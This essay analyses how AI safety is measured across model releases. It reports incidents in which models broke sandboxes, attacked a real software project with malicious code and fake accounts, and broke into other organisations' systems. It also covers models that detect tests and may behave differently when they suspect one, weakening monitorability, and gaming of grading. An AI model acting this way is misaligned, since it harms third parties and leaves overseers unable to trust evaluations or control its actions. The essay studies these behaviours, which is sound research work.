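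Mythos 5.2 followed in November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes gains in coding, reasoning and vision over the previous version. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, November 2026) reports that Anthropic tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosure meant to separate a model from other systems. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5.

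That is a twelvefold fall in an important behaviour from one version of a model to a more capable one. But the fall may be so large because Mythos 5 was unusually bad. Mythos 5.2 was hardly better than Anthropic's other recent model, Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 3.3%.

Anthropic's summary of its pre-release tests of Mythos 5 gave little warning of how the model would behave in a UK AISI cybersecurity exercise in July 2026. The summary described the model as roughly comparable to Claude Opus 4.8 on alignment, with the best result so far on an outside test of prompt injection. In the exercise, Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model's cyber safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions outside the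 exercise that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted.

Incidents like this led Anthropic to raise its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that estimate for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk from Anthropic's models as of July was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The models' apparent safety thus comes mainly from their inability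 to cause catastrophic harm, and it will weaken as they improve unless something else keeps the risk low.

The review was fairly light. It relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed it, although the company removed nothing. METR had much more access for a second review, which covered the risk that AI would speed up AI research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

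In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agreed that misalignment risk was still low for the November model. He also complained that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides by intuition, without saying beforehand what result would change its conclusion. That makes it hard to infer a trend from a run of "low" ratings, since the risk can rise while the rating stays the same.

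OpenAI and Google publish different kinds of evidence. Dragan and Popa, in Google's October 2026 account of Gemini 4 Argon, reported that the model did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. OpenAI runs fixed tests, monitors its models during training and internal use, and has auditing agents search for misbehaviour, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Neither company's evidence is comparable with Anthropic's 3.1%, which comes from Anthropic's own scenarios. The closest to a direct comparison is the November 2026 study by Latif and colleagues, which gave GPT-5.5 and two Claude models the same harmful requests. The differences between the models were small enough that blocked replies and the choice of judge could affect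 the results.

### Test awareness

Relying on any of these scores means assuming that a model behaves in a test as it would in use, and that assumption is getting weaker. OpenAI says that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

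A model that considers whether it is being tested has not necessarily concluded that it is, and may not act differently either way. The 96% figure also partly reflects the tests themselves, since many are artificial enough to make a careful reader suspicious. It does not mean that the model misbehaves in real conversations.

It does make a low failure rate much less informative. Let a be the share of test runs in which the model suspects a test. The rate of misbehaviour that evaluators see is then:

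observed rate = a × (rate when suspicious) + (1 − a) × (rate when not suspicious)

Suppose the model is suspicious in 96% of runs (a = 0.96) and the observed rate of misbehavior is 3%. If suspicion makes no difference, the rate without suspicion is also 3%. If the model never misbehaves when suspicious, all the failures come from the other 4% of runs, and the rate there is 0.03 / 0.04, or 75%. Nothing suggests that Mythos 5.2 is near this extreme, but the average score alone cannot rule it out.

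Evaluators could look separately at the runs in which the model did not become suspicious, but a test of 500 runs would have only about 20 of these. Even if the model passed all 20, its true failure rate could be as high as 14%. Those runs would also differ from the rest in other ways, since something about them kept the model from becoming suspicious.

A model's ability to distinguish tests from real use matters most. If Mythos 5.2 also suspected a test in 96% of its ordinary work, and behaved well whenever it was suspicious, it would behave well in ordinary work. A model that is suspicious mostly in tests is the dangerous case. Evaluators therefore need to know how often a model suspects a test in real use, as well as how often it does so in tests.

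Anthropic has a measure that comes closer to behaviour, in which an investigator uses tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge then scores each test conversation from 1 to 10 for whether the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of conversations with Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or higher, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. Its main criticism is that Anthropic barely estimates how much, or in which direction, awareness of being tested changed the model's behaviour. This criticism is fair, because a model that becomes more careful when it suspects a test would get the same score as one that becomes more reckless.

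Recklessness is a real possibility. AISI repeated the exercise in simulation when it investigated Mythos 5's attack on the software project. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when they asked it directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other developers behaved similarly, but to a lesser degree. A model that believes nothing is real can therefore behave worse in a test than it would in ordinary use, or it can be using that belief as an excuse, as it would in ordinary use too.

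Models have also been wrong about this because people misled them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access. But a configuration error had connected it to the internet, and it broke into other organisations' systems. These cases are weaker evidence about a model's own judgement than the AISI incident, because the false belief came from the instructions.

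Whether newer models have improved since then is disputed. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested, but disagreed about why newer ones behaved better. Either better training or the models' greater awareness of being evaluated would explain it. Test scores would be the same in both cases, but the models' behaviour in use would depend on which explanation is correct.

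Evaluators can allow for test awareness in several ways, all of them partial. They can make tests more realistic, for instance by removing inconsistencies in the data and tool responses that give a test away. Those with access to a model's internal activity can weaken the signals associated with suspicion of being tested and run the test again. If the model then behaves worse, suspicion was improving its score, although the intervention may have disturbed other things too. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting bad behaviour as evidence of a fault even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This keeps evaluators from dismissing failures, but it doesn't help them detect when a model behaves well only because it suspects a test.

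The remaining option is to watch models in real use, where no artificial scenario can reveal that they are being tested. But this depends on monitors catching misbehaviour, which is also getting harder. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in AISI's tests of new models, many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among its most capable models at controlling what it writes in its reasoning trace and at completing hidden side tasks, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Google's accidental penalty run showed one way training could make monitoring harder. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which METR reviewed, lists among its limitations that test awareness may be more common than the company believes.

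### Why safety has no counterpart to an ability index

Progress in ability is much easier to track. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. It estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model, much as item response theory does for questions, so harder benchmarks can replace older ones that saturate. In *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI (November 2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, five points above the previous best, GPT-6 Astra. The top score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

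The five-point rise in the index and the fall from 39% to 3.1% in Anthropic's sandbox test do not show that safety is improving faster than ability, because the two still have no common scale. The index also has no natural zero, so a five-point rise is not a percentage gain in ability. The results show only that a more capable model failed less often on this test, which meets just the loosest standard for safety keeping pace.

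No widely used safety index covers successive models on a stable scale. The AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, assesses what companies do about risk, including their governance and information sharing. ForesightSafety Bench ranks models against one another. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was a pilot assessment of the risk from agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. AISI's jailbreak times do compare generations of models, but only on one property.

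Epoch's method would be hard to apply to safety. It works because ability benchmarks mostly rank models similarly, so a new benchmark can continue the scale of an old one. Desai and colleagues found much weaker agreement among safety tests, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues rejected the idea of a single safety trait. If a test of agents replaced a saturated refusal test, the same line on the chart would start measuring something different.

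Safety tests also get easier over time in a way that mathematics problems mostly do not. Developers train against published jailbreaks, and attackers invent new ones, so a model's score on old attacks can rise while its resistance to current ones falls. To track safety over time, the same organisation would need to retest old models alongside new ones, with fresh attacks and the same judge each time. It would also need to report refusals of harmless requests and the severity of failures separately. Even then, the trend could be misleading, because each new model would be better than the last at recognising the test.
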